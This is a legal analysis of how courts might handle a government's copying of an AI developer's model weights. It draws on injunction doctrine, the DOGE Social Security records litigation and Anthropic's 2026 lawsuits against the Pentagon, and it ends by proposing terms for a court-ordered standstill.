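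The First World War provides some evidence of what technology is worth without the people who understand it. German firms received 70 percent of the American patents on synthetic organic chemicals between 1900 and 1910. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and its amendments, an official called the Alien Property Custodian seized enemy-owned patents. Starting in 1919, he sold many of them for a total of $271,850 to the Chemical Foundation, a new corporation that would license them to American companies on equal terms.

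The government later sued to cancel the sales, alleging that domestic manufacturers had deceived officials to protect a monopoly. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to cancel them in *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926). Congress had authorized the seizure, and the Court held that Congress could confiscate enemy property without paying for it. The ruling would give the government little help in defending a seizure of model weights, because an American developer is not an enemy owner and an unauthorized seizure lacks the statutory basis that this one had.

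Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied what the licenses did for American invention. The Foundation had licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms by 1926. Moser and Voena sorted 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow technical categories, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. They then compared how much patenting by Americans changed after 1918:

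effect = change in licensed categories − change in other categories

This method removes influences that affected all categories equally, such as better scientific education. In the basic estimate, licensed categories gained 0.151 extra American patents a year. The average category had 0.619, so the gain was about 24 percent. The paper's summary figure is 20 percent.

The companies chose which patents to license, so the licensed fields may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. Moser and Voena found that companies tended to choose fields where Americans had been weak, and further tests suggested that the basic estimate was, if anything, too low. French inventors, who could not get the licenses, showed no similar gain. But when Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main category, the gain fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, although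 the effect of each additional license was significant. Patent counts are also weak evidence of how well American factories could make the chemicals.

Most licensing happened between 1919 and 1922, but the strongest effects on patent applications began around 1929. In the meantime, American companies struggled to use what they had. DuPont's first batches of synthetic indigo came out green. The German company BASF had patented its ammonia process in great detail but left out the particulars of the catalysts, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. Winthrop Chemical had Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make 63 drugs because the government had jailed or deported the German supervisors. Each license DuPont held raised its patenting by about four times as much as a license held by another company, which fits the idea that people learn a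 process by carrying it out.

The German firms kept their expertise and recovered quickly. Their inventors' American patents fell from 259 in 1911 to 32 in 1919, then rose to 353 in 1930. An AI developer might recover in the same way if its staff stayed. In jhallard's imagined conflict between the government and a developer, several key researchers resign after officials force the company to change its model, and the company falls behind. A court could return everything that officials took, but it could not bring those researchers back.

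### Weights that run without their makers

The comparison with German chemistry is weakest for someone who only wants to use the model. A patent describes a process that somebody still has to carry out, which Winthrop found difficult with Bayer's drugs. Weights are a finished product, ready to run. A secret model may need software that is not public, but officials who control the building can copy that too.

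Know-how matters more for keeping up with newer models. In jhallard's view, access to a single fixed model is "a depreciating asset", because newer models soon overtake it. Officials would then need a successor, and they could not learn from the weights how to train one. They might still learn faster than DuPont's chemists did, because AI researchers change jobs often and publish some of their methods. A capable copied model could also help by writing code and answering technical questions, whereas Bayer's machines could not help Winthrop work out how to run them.

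If the government argued from all this that a copy is worth little without the developer's staff, it would be partly right about an agency that wants to build better models, much less so about one that only wants to run the model it has, and wrong about a rival. A rival's engineers already have most of the skills they need and could use the weights and recipes to improve their own models. A judge can do little about what officials remember, so it may be more useful to stop them from telling people who could act on it.

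## When a court calls a harm irreparable

A developer that wants a preliminary injunction against officials who have copied its weights must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm. Its lawyers might argue as follows:

1. Nobody can undo the copying of model weights.
2. If nobody can undo a harm, no remedy can adequately repair it.
3. Copying model weights is therefore irreparable harm.

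The first premise is true often enough, although deleting a copy that has stayed sealed undoes most of the damage.

A harm that cannot be undone may still be adequately repaired. If a driver destroys somebody's car, courts treat the price of another car as an adequate remedy. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a government employee wanted a court to block her dismissal while she appealed against it. She could never get back the weeks away from her job, but back pay could make up for them, and the Supreme Court ruled against her. It reasoned that the possibility of adequate relief later weighs heavily against calling a harm irreparable.

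A harm can be irreparable even if a court can undo most of what happened. The steel companies could get their mills back, but Justice Black still counted the damage in their favor because it might be impossible to measure. A developer therefore needs evidence that money would not cover its loss and that an order at the end of the case would come too late or leave too much of the harm unremedied. The fact that copying is irreversible supports both points but does not prove them.

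### Secrets that are lost and secrets that are used

Some trade-secret rulings appear to favor a developer that claims irreparable harm. In *FMC Corp. v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co.* (1984), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, wrote that a trade secret "once lost is, of course, lost forever" and that money could not measure the loss. Some trial judges treated this remark as a rule and presumed irreparable harm once an owner had shown that somebody had probably misappropriated a secret.

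The Second Circuit rejected that reading in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corp.* (2009). Wabtec had made railway brakes under license, using Faiveley's trade secrets, and made a competing product after the license ended. A trial judge granted Faiveley a preliminary injunction, but the appeals court vacated it because Wabtec was using the secrets without spreading them. The court said a presumption of irreparable harm might make sense if the party that took a secret is likely to pass it on or otherwise destroy its value. If that party only wants to profit from the secret and keeps it confidential, "an award of damages will often provide a complete remedy".

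An agency that keeps copied weights to itself looks more like Wabtec than like someone about to publish them. The public and the developer's competitors still don't have the secret, so it isn't lost in the sense that worried the court in *FMC*. A court could also value the agency's use at the fee the developer would have charged. The agency is less threatening than Wabtec in one respect, because Wabtec was competing for Faiveley's customers.

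The developer could reply that *Faiveley* left room for cases in which the holder will probably spread the secret or ruin its value. But a judge will want evidence that officials are likely to do either. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a recent case in which such evidence mattered, *Archetype Capital Partners v. Bullock Legal Group*. A founder of Archetype, which funds lawsuits, had left for a law firm and kept a company laptop containing its secrets. A federal judge in Nevada found that "mere possession of a laptop that contains confidential information" was too speculative a harm. The judge still granted an injunction, because Archetype also alleged that the firm had used Archetype's models to take on many more cases and win a multibillion-dollar settlement.

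An agency with no customers produces no market effects of that kind. The government can cite the laptop case if officials have only stored the weights, or *Faiveley* if they have run the model only for their own purposes. The developer's best evidence would show that somebody has shared the weights or plans to. Without it, the developer might have to rely on losses that have no market price, such as the loss of control over how officials use its model. The steel companies' loss of control over wages was somewhat similar, but the trade-secret cases are mostly about sales.

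### DOGE and the Social Security records

The closest recent case against the federal government, the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), is about personal data. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize the government's technology. Its staff soon sought access to the Social Security Administration's records, which include Social Security numbers, bank details and medical histories. Judge Toby Heytens recounts that career officials resisted and then resigned, and that a new acting head of the agency gave DOGE staff access.

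Two unions and an advocacy group for retirees, with seven million members in total, sued in Maryland. They relied mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets an agency's employees see personal records only if they need them for their work. Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order on March 20, 2025, and a preliminary injunction on April 17. Both orders barred the DOGE team from records that identified people and required its members to "disgorge and delete" the personal data they already had. Under the injunction, trained and vetted team members could still use anonymized records, and could see particular records that identified people if they explained in writing why they needed them.

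The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states, voted nine to six not to suspend the injunction. The Supreme Court suspended it on June 6 in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*. The majority listed the four questions of the *Nken* test and concluded that "under the present circumstances" the team could have the records it wanted for its work, but it didn't explain how it had answered any of the questions.

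Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that a party asking for a stay must show irreparable harm of its own. She thought the government had shown only that it did not want to wait. Hollander had repeatedly asked why the team needed unrestricted access at once, and found the answers vague and contradictory. In a dispute over model weights, the government would probably be better prepared. It could file sworn statements about national security, as it did in 1952. A court that was willing to grant a stay for an efficiency program would presumably take those statements seriously.

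The stay covered the whole injunction, including the order to delete. Two months later, Hollander said at a hearing that "the horse has left the barn".

### The corrections of January 2026

On January 16, 2026, nine months after the injunction, the government notified Hollander that some of what it had told her was wrong. The Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) describes the corrections in milder terms than a Fourth Circuit dissent by Judge Robert King.

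Before the restraining order, a member of the DOGE team emailed DOGE staff outside the agency an encrypted file that probably held personal data on about 1,000 people. Also before the order, team members spent ten days sharing data through the servers of Cloudflare, an outside company, without the agency's approval. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still on the servers.

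After Hollander issued the restraining order, the agency took four days to cut off the team's access, and one member searched personal records on the last morning. The agency then gave members new access twice. One grant lasted from April 9 to June 11, which covered the entire time the injunction was in force. The government said that nobody had used one of the grants and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the other to see personal data. It also disclosed that a team member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results, though the agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

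Two whistleblowers made more serious allegations. Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, reported in August 2025 that DOGE staff had copied a database covering every Social Security number ever issued and put the copy on a cloud server that the agency did not oversee. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was no evidence of a breach, but Borges had no access to the server and could not check. The second whistleblower reported, according to press accounts, that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had a copy of at least one such database on a thumb drive and planned to share it with his new employer, a government contractor. Nobody has proved either allegation in court. The second, if true, is very close to what an AI developer has most reason to fear, which is that someone with access to the weights will take a copy to another company.

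### Why the injunction fell

The Fourth Circuit vacated the injunction on April 10, 2026, by nine votes to six. All nine judges in the majority agreed that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, but only Chief Judge Albert Diaz and Judge Pamela Harris joined Heytens's explanation. The other six in the majority thought that the Supreme Court's stay had already settled the appeal, and they dealt with irreparable harm in one paragraph.

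Heytens first held, with the support of the six dissenters, that the plaintiffs had suffered a real injury and could sue. The government had argued that it made no difference which of its employees looked at the records. Heytens asked readers to imagine a patient who gives a private journal to a psychiatrist, who then hands it to the office janitor. The patient is injured as soon as the janitor reads it, even if the janitor never tells anyone. An AI developer could use this reasoning to answer the claim that copying does no harm until somebody publishes or sells the copy.

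But Heytens also held that a real injury may still be reparable. Relying on *Sampson*, he identified two remedies that might be available at the end of the case. The Privacy Act provides damages for intentional or willful violations, and the plaintiffs had made little effort to explain why money would not be enough. After a trial, Hollander could also order the team to destroy any illegally obtained data and any work derived from it. Such an order looked workable because, on the evidence she had in April 2025, only eleven people inside the government had access.

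He then pointed out that a preliminary injunction is meant to prevent further harm while a case continues, but because of the Supreme Court's stay, this one "cannot currently protect anyone from anything". King answered that a stay granted in June could not show that Hollander had been wrong in April. King's objection seems right, because if a stay could count against the original finding of harm, getting a stay would also help the government win the appeal.

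King's main complaint was about the evidence. The plaintiffs had warned from the start that DOGE staff would misuse the data, and Hollander had set that risk aside as too speculative. The outside file transfer had already happened by then, but only the government could have known. When the corrections arrived, Heytens called them "alarming" but held that an appeals court must judge an injunction on what the trial judge knew when she granted it. King thought this rewarded the government for giving her false information. He would have used the corrected evidence and upheld the injunction. He also argued that even on the original evidence, neither money nor a later order could adequately repair the harm, because waiting for the end of the case "lets the proverbial genie out of the bottle".

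Heytens was applying the ordinary rule for appeals, and he left the plaintiffs free to ask Hollander for a new order. But the result is that plaintiffs whose secrets the government holds need evidence of misuse to get early protection, and they may be unable to get that evidence until the case is well under way.

### Multiplying the odds

The judges also argued about likelihood of success, another part of the *Winter* test. In a similar case in 2025, *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent*, Judge Julius Richardson had pointed out that a plaintiff who must win on several independent issues has a lower chance of winning overall than on any one of them:

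chance of winning the case = chance on issue 1 × chance on issue 2 × … × chance on the last issue

A plaintiff with a 75 percent chance of winning each of five issues has only a 24 percent chance of winning all five. Richardson concluded that such a plaintiff needs an extremely high likelihood of success on each issue.

Nine judges disavowed this approach. Heytens doubted that anyone could usefully say whether a plaintiff had a 75 or an 80 percent chance of winning on a point of law. He also noted that legal issues are often not independent, since a judge who accepts one argument may be more likely to accept the next. Richardson replied that he had never required judges to assign numbers, and that the laws of probability apply to judges too. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that lawyers estimate such odds every day when they decide whether to take a case or settle it.

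Richardson is right about the arithmetic, and Heytens is probably right that judges would put poor numbers into it. The arithmetic would also not always hurt an AI developer. A developer could argue that the copying was an unreasonable seizure and, alternatively, that the President had no power to order it. It needs only one of these arguments to succeed:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails)

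Suppose the developer has two independent arguments on this part of the case, either of which would be enough, and each has an even chance of succeeding. Its chance on this part is then 75 percent. If it must also show that the case is not moot and that the law allows it to seek an injunction, with a 75 percent chance on each, its overall chance falls to 42 percent. A judge might grant the injunction because each step seems likely, but refuse it after multiplying the chances.

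### Back in the trial court

Within days of the appeal ruling, Hollander restarted the case and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Her order in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026) cites Heytens's statement that the parties could introduce further evidence about the corrections.

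The Social Security Administration asked Judge Hollander to withdraw the order, arguing that the case was moot because every member of the DOGE team had left the agency. It also argued that the plaintiffs could not demand evidence of misuse because they had sued only over access to the data. On June 26 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland denied the request. According to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*, this kept open discovery into whether DOGE had defied Hollander's orders to stop using the data.

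In a parallel case that has got further, a judge ruled in October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management had unlawfully given DOGE access to its records on federal employees. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that after the ruling the plaintiffs were still asking for the deletion of copies that DOGE staff had. Some twenty months after the first fights over DOGE's access, the plaintiffs therefore did not yet have the corrective order that Heytens thought might be available at the end of a case.

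### From personal records to model weights

The government would certainly cite the Social Security case against an AI developer, but the decision binds few of the courts that might hear the dispute, since a developer could probably sue outside the Fourth Circuit, in California or Washington, D.C. Even within the Fourth Circuit, only three judges signed the full reasoning on irreparable harm, and they limited it to the evidence from April 2025. The Supreme Court's stay may carry more weight. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Court said its interim orders should inform how lower courts use their discretion "in like cases", and Richardson reads this as binding on those courts.

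The developer could answer that its case is different because the Social Security Administration already held the records lawfully, and the dispute was over which of its employees could see them. In an unauthorized seizure of weights, the government would have had no right to the files. A stay that let the agency show its own records to its own staff would be of little help in deciding whether officials may keep something they took from a private company.

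The government can argue that if damages might compensate people when strangers read their medical histories, they will surely compensate a developer for lost license fees. But Heytens could point to the Privacy Act, which provides damages to individuals but not to companies. The developer would have to find another way to get compensation, and the more doubtful that is, the stronger its claim that the harm is irreparable. It could also give the explanation that the unions did not. For example, an economist could testify that it is hard to estimate what a leading model would have earned if its owner had remained the only one who held it.

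A corrective injunction also helps a developer less than it helps the people in the Social Security database. A Social Security number stays with someone for life, so deleting a stolen copy after two years of litigation still protects that person for decades. A developer's lead is short, so by then the same order would restore its exclusivity over a model that few people still want to buy. Richardson quoted the law professor Samuel Bray's view that a court should ask whether it must act now "to preserve its ability to act in the future". By that test, a developer's best argument for irreparable harm may be the model's short commercial life, rather than the fact that nobody can undo the copying.

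The government can weaken this argument by promising to keep the weights away from rivals, but the Social Security case gives a judge some reason to doubt such promises. Hollander heard that a small team was working under the agency's supervision, and the agency later could not say what the team had put on an outside server. A developer should therefore ask early for records of who has opened or moved the files. Destroying such records can hurt a private defendant's case. In another case that WilmerHale describes, a company deleted access logs six days after its opponent sued, and a Delaware judge allowed the jury to presume that the logs were unfavorable to the company.

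## Interim orders and the speed of copying

Even a developer that collects its evidence quickly may reach court too late, because officials can copy weights faster than most judges can rule. The steel companies moved about as fast as anyone can, but Sawyer had held the mills for eleven hours before a judge heard both sides. In that time, officials with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro sixteen times.

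A judge can act sooner than that. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order before the other side has answered, if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would happen before then. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. A developer with its papers ready might get an order within hours. But government lawyers can usually reach a courtroom at short notice, so a judge may prefer to wait for them, as Judge Bastian did in 1952. The developer also has to know that the copying is happening in order to ask for an order.

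### Anthropic's two lawsuits

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is recent evidence of how fast courts move against the government in a national security case and how much they defer to the executive. The government was trying to stop people from using Claude and seized no weights, so the case is only indirect evidence of how courts would treat a copied model.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic would not give up its two bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that, besides the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, there was a threat to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that someone could use to sabotage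 or subvert a government system.

Rozenshtein thought that if the government issued an order under the Act, Anthropic would most likely comply under protest, since refusing is a crime, and immediately ask for a restraining order. Courts sometimes grant these within days. That works for a dispute over contract terms, because a judge can restore the old terms. But if the government demanded the weights, complying would give it a copy, so the developer would need the restraining order before it complied.

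Hegseth carried out the other threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. Different courts review decisions under each, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the formal determination it was challenging there until March 19.

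Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to stay the agency's designation, which means suspending it while the court reviews it. The court refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly.

The table below counts the days from the government's action to each ruling. The action came on April 8, 1952 in the steel case, February 27, 2026 in the California case and March 3, 2026 in the Washington case. The last column gives the connection speed needed to copy a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in that number of days.

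| Ruling | Days | Speed, in megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steel: restraining order refused | 1 | 93 |
| Steel: preliminary injunction | 21 | 4.4 |
| Steel: Supreme Court's decision | 55 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, California: preliminary injunction | 27 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic, Washington: stay refused | 36 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, California: final ruling | 181 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic, Washington: decision | 206 | 0.4 |

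A developer that limits outbound traffic to 10 megabits per second, a very slow connection, delays copying by about nine days. That might be enough time to get a restraining order but not any of the preliminary injunctions.

Anthropic caused some of the delay in the California case by waiting ten days after Trump's announcement to sue. By the time Lin ruled, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about it, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a government contract. The injunction stopped most of the damage because hesitant customers could stay. A similar injunction would do much less for a developer if someone else already had a copy of its weights.

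### A stay of one day

After the Court of Appeals suspended Pine's injunction, three days passed before the Supreme Court added its condition about wages. During those days, no court order limited what Sawyer could do with the mills. He changed nothing, and the companies suffered very little harm. When the government wrongly holds a mill for a day, the owner loses roughly a day's control of it.

Suppose instead that a judge forbids officials to copy a developer's weights. The government appeals, and the appeals court suspends the order for one day so that it can read the papers. The next day it refuses a longer stay, and the order takes effect again. Officials who copied the weights during that day did not violate the order, because it was suspended. A connection running at 10 gigabits per second can transfer 108 terabytes in a day. The restored order comes too late to prevent the copying,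 even though no judge ever decided that the government should have the weights.

A day's stay is most dangerous when the order arrived in time to prevent the first copy. It matters less if the officials keep their copy sealed, because deleting it later still undoes most of the harm. It also matters less if they copied everything before the developer sued, because another day then changes only what they can do next, such as sending the files to a contractor.

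Appeals courts often grant short pauses of this kind, known as administrative stays, because in most cases a few days make little difference. When Lin made her final ruling in August, the government asked her for a seven-day administrative stay of the permanent injunction. She refused, noting that it had obeyed the preliminary injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm. It had appealed that earlier order but had never asked for an emergency stay. In a dispute over weights, the government probably would ask for one, and a court could not cite months of compliance as a reason to refuse.

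### Choosing the less costly mistake

A judge who must rule within days will sometimes make mistakes. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that the rules for preliminary injunctions make most sense as a way to limit the expected harm from such mistakes. Posner turned this idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986).

Hospital Products made surgical staplers and had tried to end its contract with its distributor, American Hospital Supply. The distributor won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract alive until trial. On appeal, Posner reasoned that the trial judge could have made either of two mistakes. If he refused the injunction and the distributor later won the case, the distributor would have suffered harm that it should not have suffered. If he granted it and the distributor later lost, the harm would fall on Hospital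 Products. In both cases only irreparable harm counts, since the court can deal with the rest at the end. So a judge should grant the injunction if:

p × Hp > (1 − p) × Hd

Here p is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants the order. Harm to outsiders goes on whichever side it belongs. One can rearrange the formula to find how strong a case the plaintiff needs:

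p > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd)

Suppose an owner has a 40 percent chance of winning, the asset is worth 100, and an injunction would cause the government an unrecoverable loss of 30. If the asset is a steel mill, a court can restore perhaps 90 percent of its value at the end of the case, so Hp is only 10. If it is a set of copied weights, the court may be able to restore only 20 percent, so Hp is 80. In the last row of the table, the weights are the same but the government would lose 80 from the delay, perhaps because it needs the model for a war.

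| Asset | Hp | Hd | p × Hp | (1 − p) × Hd | Injunction? | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 10 | 30 | 4 | 18 | No | 75% |
| Copied weights | 80 | 30 | 32 | 18 | Yes | 27% |
| Copied weights, urgent need | 80 | 80 | 32 | 48 | No | 50% |

These invented numbers illustrate how the difference between mills and weights affects the decision. In the first two rows, the owner's legal case is equally good and the government's need is the same. The owner of the weights gets an injunction because a court could do so little to help that owner later.

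A real court might still refuse, because the *Winter* test requires the owner to show that it is likely to win, and a 40 percent chance falls short. Posner wrote 22 years before *Winter* and presented the formula as a summary of the existing test, not a new legal standard. Applied literally, though, the formula would give some owners relief that they could not get under *Winter*.

Posner's view of irreparable harm is also narrower than Justice Black's in the steel case. Black relied partly on how hard it would be to measure the companies' damage. Posner thought this a fairly weak reason, since a court that has to guess at damages is as likely to award too much as too little. He was more troubled that Hospital Products was insolvent and might never pay. The United States can pay its debts, but the law often prevents people from suing it for money, which can leave a developer in the same position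 as a creditor of a bankrupt company.

Mullenix (1987) argued in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* that the formula is falsely objective, because nobody knows the probabilities and judges would be presenting their own impressions as arithmetic. The objection is strongest for Hd in a national security case. In the example, the developer wins if Hd is below 53 and loses if it is higher. If the evidence is classified, the government can claim 80 instead of 30, and the developer may have no way to dispute the figure. But a judge who writes only that the government's interests are "weighty" makes the same guess without stating it, whereas the formula at least shows which guess decided the case.

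### Judge Pine's doubt

The formula gives some support to Judge Pine's doubt that he needed to balance the harms once he had found the steel seizure illegal. As p approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so almost any irreparable harm to the owner is enough to justify an injunction. With a 95 percent chance of winning, even the mill owner in the example gets an injunction unless the government's harm exceeds 190, nearly twice what the mill is worth.

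The formula also leaves out any harm the government suffers if it turns out to be in the wrong. Hd counts only if the defendant wins, which is why the formula multiplies it by 1 − p. Pine similarly thought that if Truman had no right to seize the mills, losing them was not an injury for a court to weigh.

Courts have not settled on this view. In *Winter* itself, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because the public interest in training outweighed the harm to marine mammals, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. Fourteen years later, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, it suspended a vaccination and testing rule for large employers that it thought probably unlawful, and declined to weigh the lives the rule might save against its costs. Lin had already found the measures against Anthropic unlawful when she considered the permanent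 injunction, but she still applied a four-part test that includes the balance of hardships and the public interest. She found the test easy to apply because the government had shown no specific danger that the measures would avert. A developer should therefore expect to argue about hardship and the public interest even when it is sure to win on the merits.

Another weakness of Pine's approach is that it relied on his own certainty. The appeals judges who suspended his injunction were much less sure. He turned out to be right, but the next court makes its own estimate of p, and if that estimate is wrong, the government may have time to copy the weights before the error is corrected.

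### Gains that the government keeps

A wrong decision can also leave somebody with an undeserved gain. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argued that courts should count such gains when they are hard to reverse. His example is a company that holds a patent on a chemical process and sues a rival for doing research with a similar one. If a judge wrongly lets the research go on, the patent holder suffers, but the rival also keeps what it has learned. It has less reason to settle, and less reason to look for a process that does not infringe the patent. Lichtman would add these benefits to the formula:

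p × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − p) × (Hd + Bp)

Bd is the defendant's lasting benefit if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Bp is the plaintiff's lasting benefit if the judge wrongly grants it.

Sawyer got little of lasting value from running the mills. An agency with copied weights might keep the work the model did for it, any derivative models, and whatever its staff learned. The greater the need the government claims, the larger this gain probably is, so a strong affidavit about need would raise both Hd and Bd. The owner lost in the last row of the table. If the government would gain 80 from having the model and lose 80 from not having it, and the owner would gain nothing lasting from a mistaken injunction, the left side of that row becomes 64 and the right side stays at 48, so the owner wins.

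But the owner would probably gain something from a mistaken injunction, since it would have exclusivity it had no right to for as long as the case lasted. If that gain were as large as the harm it would suffer from a mistaken refusal, both brackets would come to 160, and the judge would only have to ask who was more likely to win. Lichtman himself wanted judges to concentrate on the merits. I would not expect the brackets to match so closely for weights, because a mistaken injunction only delays the government, whereas a mistaken refusal may end the owner's exclusivity for good. If the owner's gain were 10, for example, the right side would be 54 and the owner would still win.

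Lichtman considers the objection that an unexpected benefit is a windfall nobody should mind. The government could argue this forcefully, since a stronger defense benefits the public. But an agency that can keep its gains after losing in court has less reason to negotiate for a license and more reason to copy the weights first.

### Deference in the Anthropic rulings

A court can decide such a case almost entirely on the harm an order would do to the government, as the D.C. Circuit did when it refused a stay in April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its lost business even if it won. They declined to consider whether it was likely to win. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges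 manage how the military obtains AI during a war, and ruled for the government on that comparison alone.

The D.C. Circuit took nearly the reverse of Pine's approach, weighing the harms and putting off the legal question, whereas Pine had considered the law and doubted that the harms mattered. To refuse relief without estimating p, the owner's chance of winning, a judge has to believe that the government's harm (Hd) is far greater than the owner's (Hp). If p might be as high as 90 percent, Hd has to be at least nine times Hp.

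The government would quote this order against a developer whose weights officials had copied, because that developer would also be a single private company with a mainly financial loss. The developer could answer that the D.C. Circuit was worried about forcing the military to keep using a supplier it did not trust, whereas an order against copying would not force the military to use anything. The developer should also bring evidence of harm to other people, such as the danger of a leak, which would count in its favor in the formula.

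The judges also lacked some of the facts. They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for updates to Claude, and asked both sides to explain whether the company could affect its models after delivery. By August, it was undisputed in the California case that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided that case on August 27. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the statute. But she rejected the one claim modeled on the steel case, that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude. She found that Anthropic had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the President clearly lacked the authority.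 A developer whose weights were seized could make a stronger argument, since a President needs more authority to take something than to stop buying it, but it would still have to argue the point properly.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority called for more deference on national security questions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology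 trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, criticizes the ruling as a danger to any supplier that insists on contract terms.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

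Deference to officials can hurt an owner in two ways under the formula. It lowers p when a judge defers on whether the officials' action was justified, and it raises Hd when the judge defers on how badly they need the model. The first effect should be weaker in an unauthorized seizure. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's judgment under a statute that gave it some discretion, and officials who act without any statute have no such discretion. But their affidavits about need would carry just as much weight.

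### A standstill order for weights

If Hd is the developer's main problem, it can ask for a standstill order, which costs the government less than a full injunction. No court has written one for model weights. The main terms might be:

1. Within 24 hours, the agency gives the judge a sworn list of every copy, where it is, and everyone who has had access to it.
2. Nobody makes another copy, moves an existing one, or gives anyone new access. The agency may make the temporary copies in a computer's memory that are necessary to run the model.
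3. Nobody trains the model further, merges it with another, or trains another model on its outputs.
4. The agency keeps a log of every time someone opens the files or runs the model, and sends it to a neutral custodian as it is written.
5. The custodian takes all copies except one working copy, and holds the keys needed to decrypt any backup.
6. The same terms apply to contractors and other agencies that have received the files.

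The second term needs the exception because a large model runs on many chips at once, each of which loads part of the weights, so a ban on all copying would also prevent use of the model. If the government has no urgent need for the model, the judge can leave out the exception and have the custodian take the working copy too.

The custodian could be a special master with a security clearance and a technical staff. Another agency would be cheaper, but it would answer to the same President. Without the logs, the developer may have no way to see what officials are doing with the model. When the Pentagon used Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts and depended on the contract to limit how officials used the model. The custodian should receive each log entry immediately, because officials who run the machines can alter a log stored on them.

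Such an order can succeed where a full injunction fails. In the last row of the table, the government would lose 80 if it had to stop using the model. Suppose a standstill order would let it keep running one copy, reducing its loss to 20, and would still prevent 60 of the 80 in harm to the owner. The left side is 0.4 × 60 = 24 and the right side is 0.6 × 20 = 12, so a judge using the formula would grant the order. The government might object that it needs to adapt the model for military work, which the order's third term forbids. The judge could let it apply in private for permission to make a specific adaptation, and require it to give any resulting model to the custodian when the case ends.

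Judges normally require the party that wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which covers the other side's losses if the order proves mistaken. American Hospital Supply's bond was $5 million. A developer's bond could cover the custodian's fees and the cost of idle computers, but it could not compensate for a military operation that went badly for lack of the model.

The order would be harder to police than the Supreme Court's condition on steel wages, because officials can copy a file in secret. They may also break the order through carelessness, as when the Social Security Administration gave DOGE staff new access to records despite an injunction. A sworn list of copies, naming an official responsible for each, would at least give the judge someone to question.

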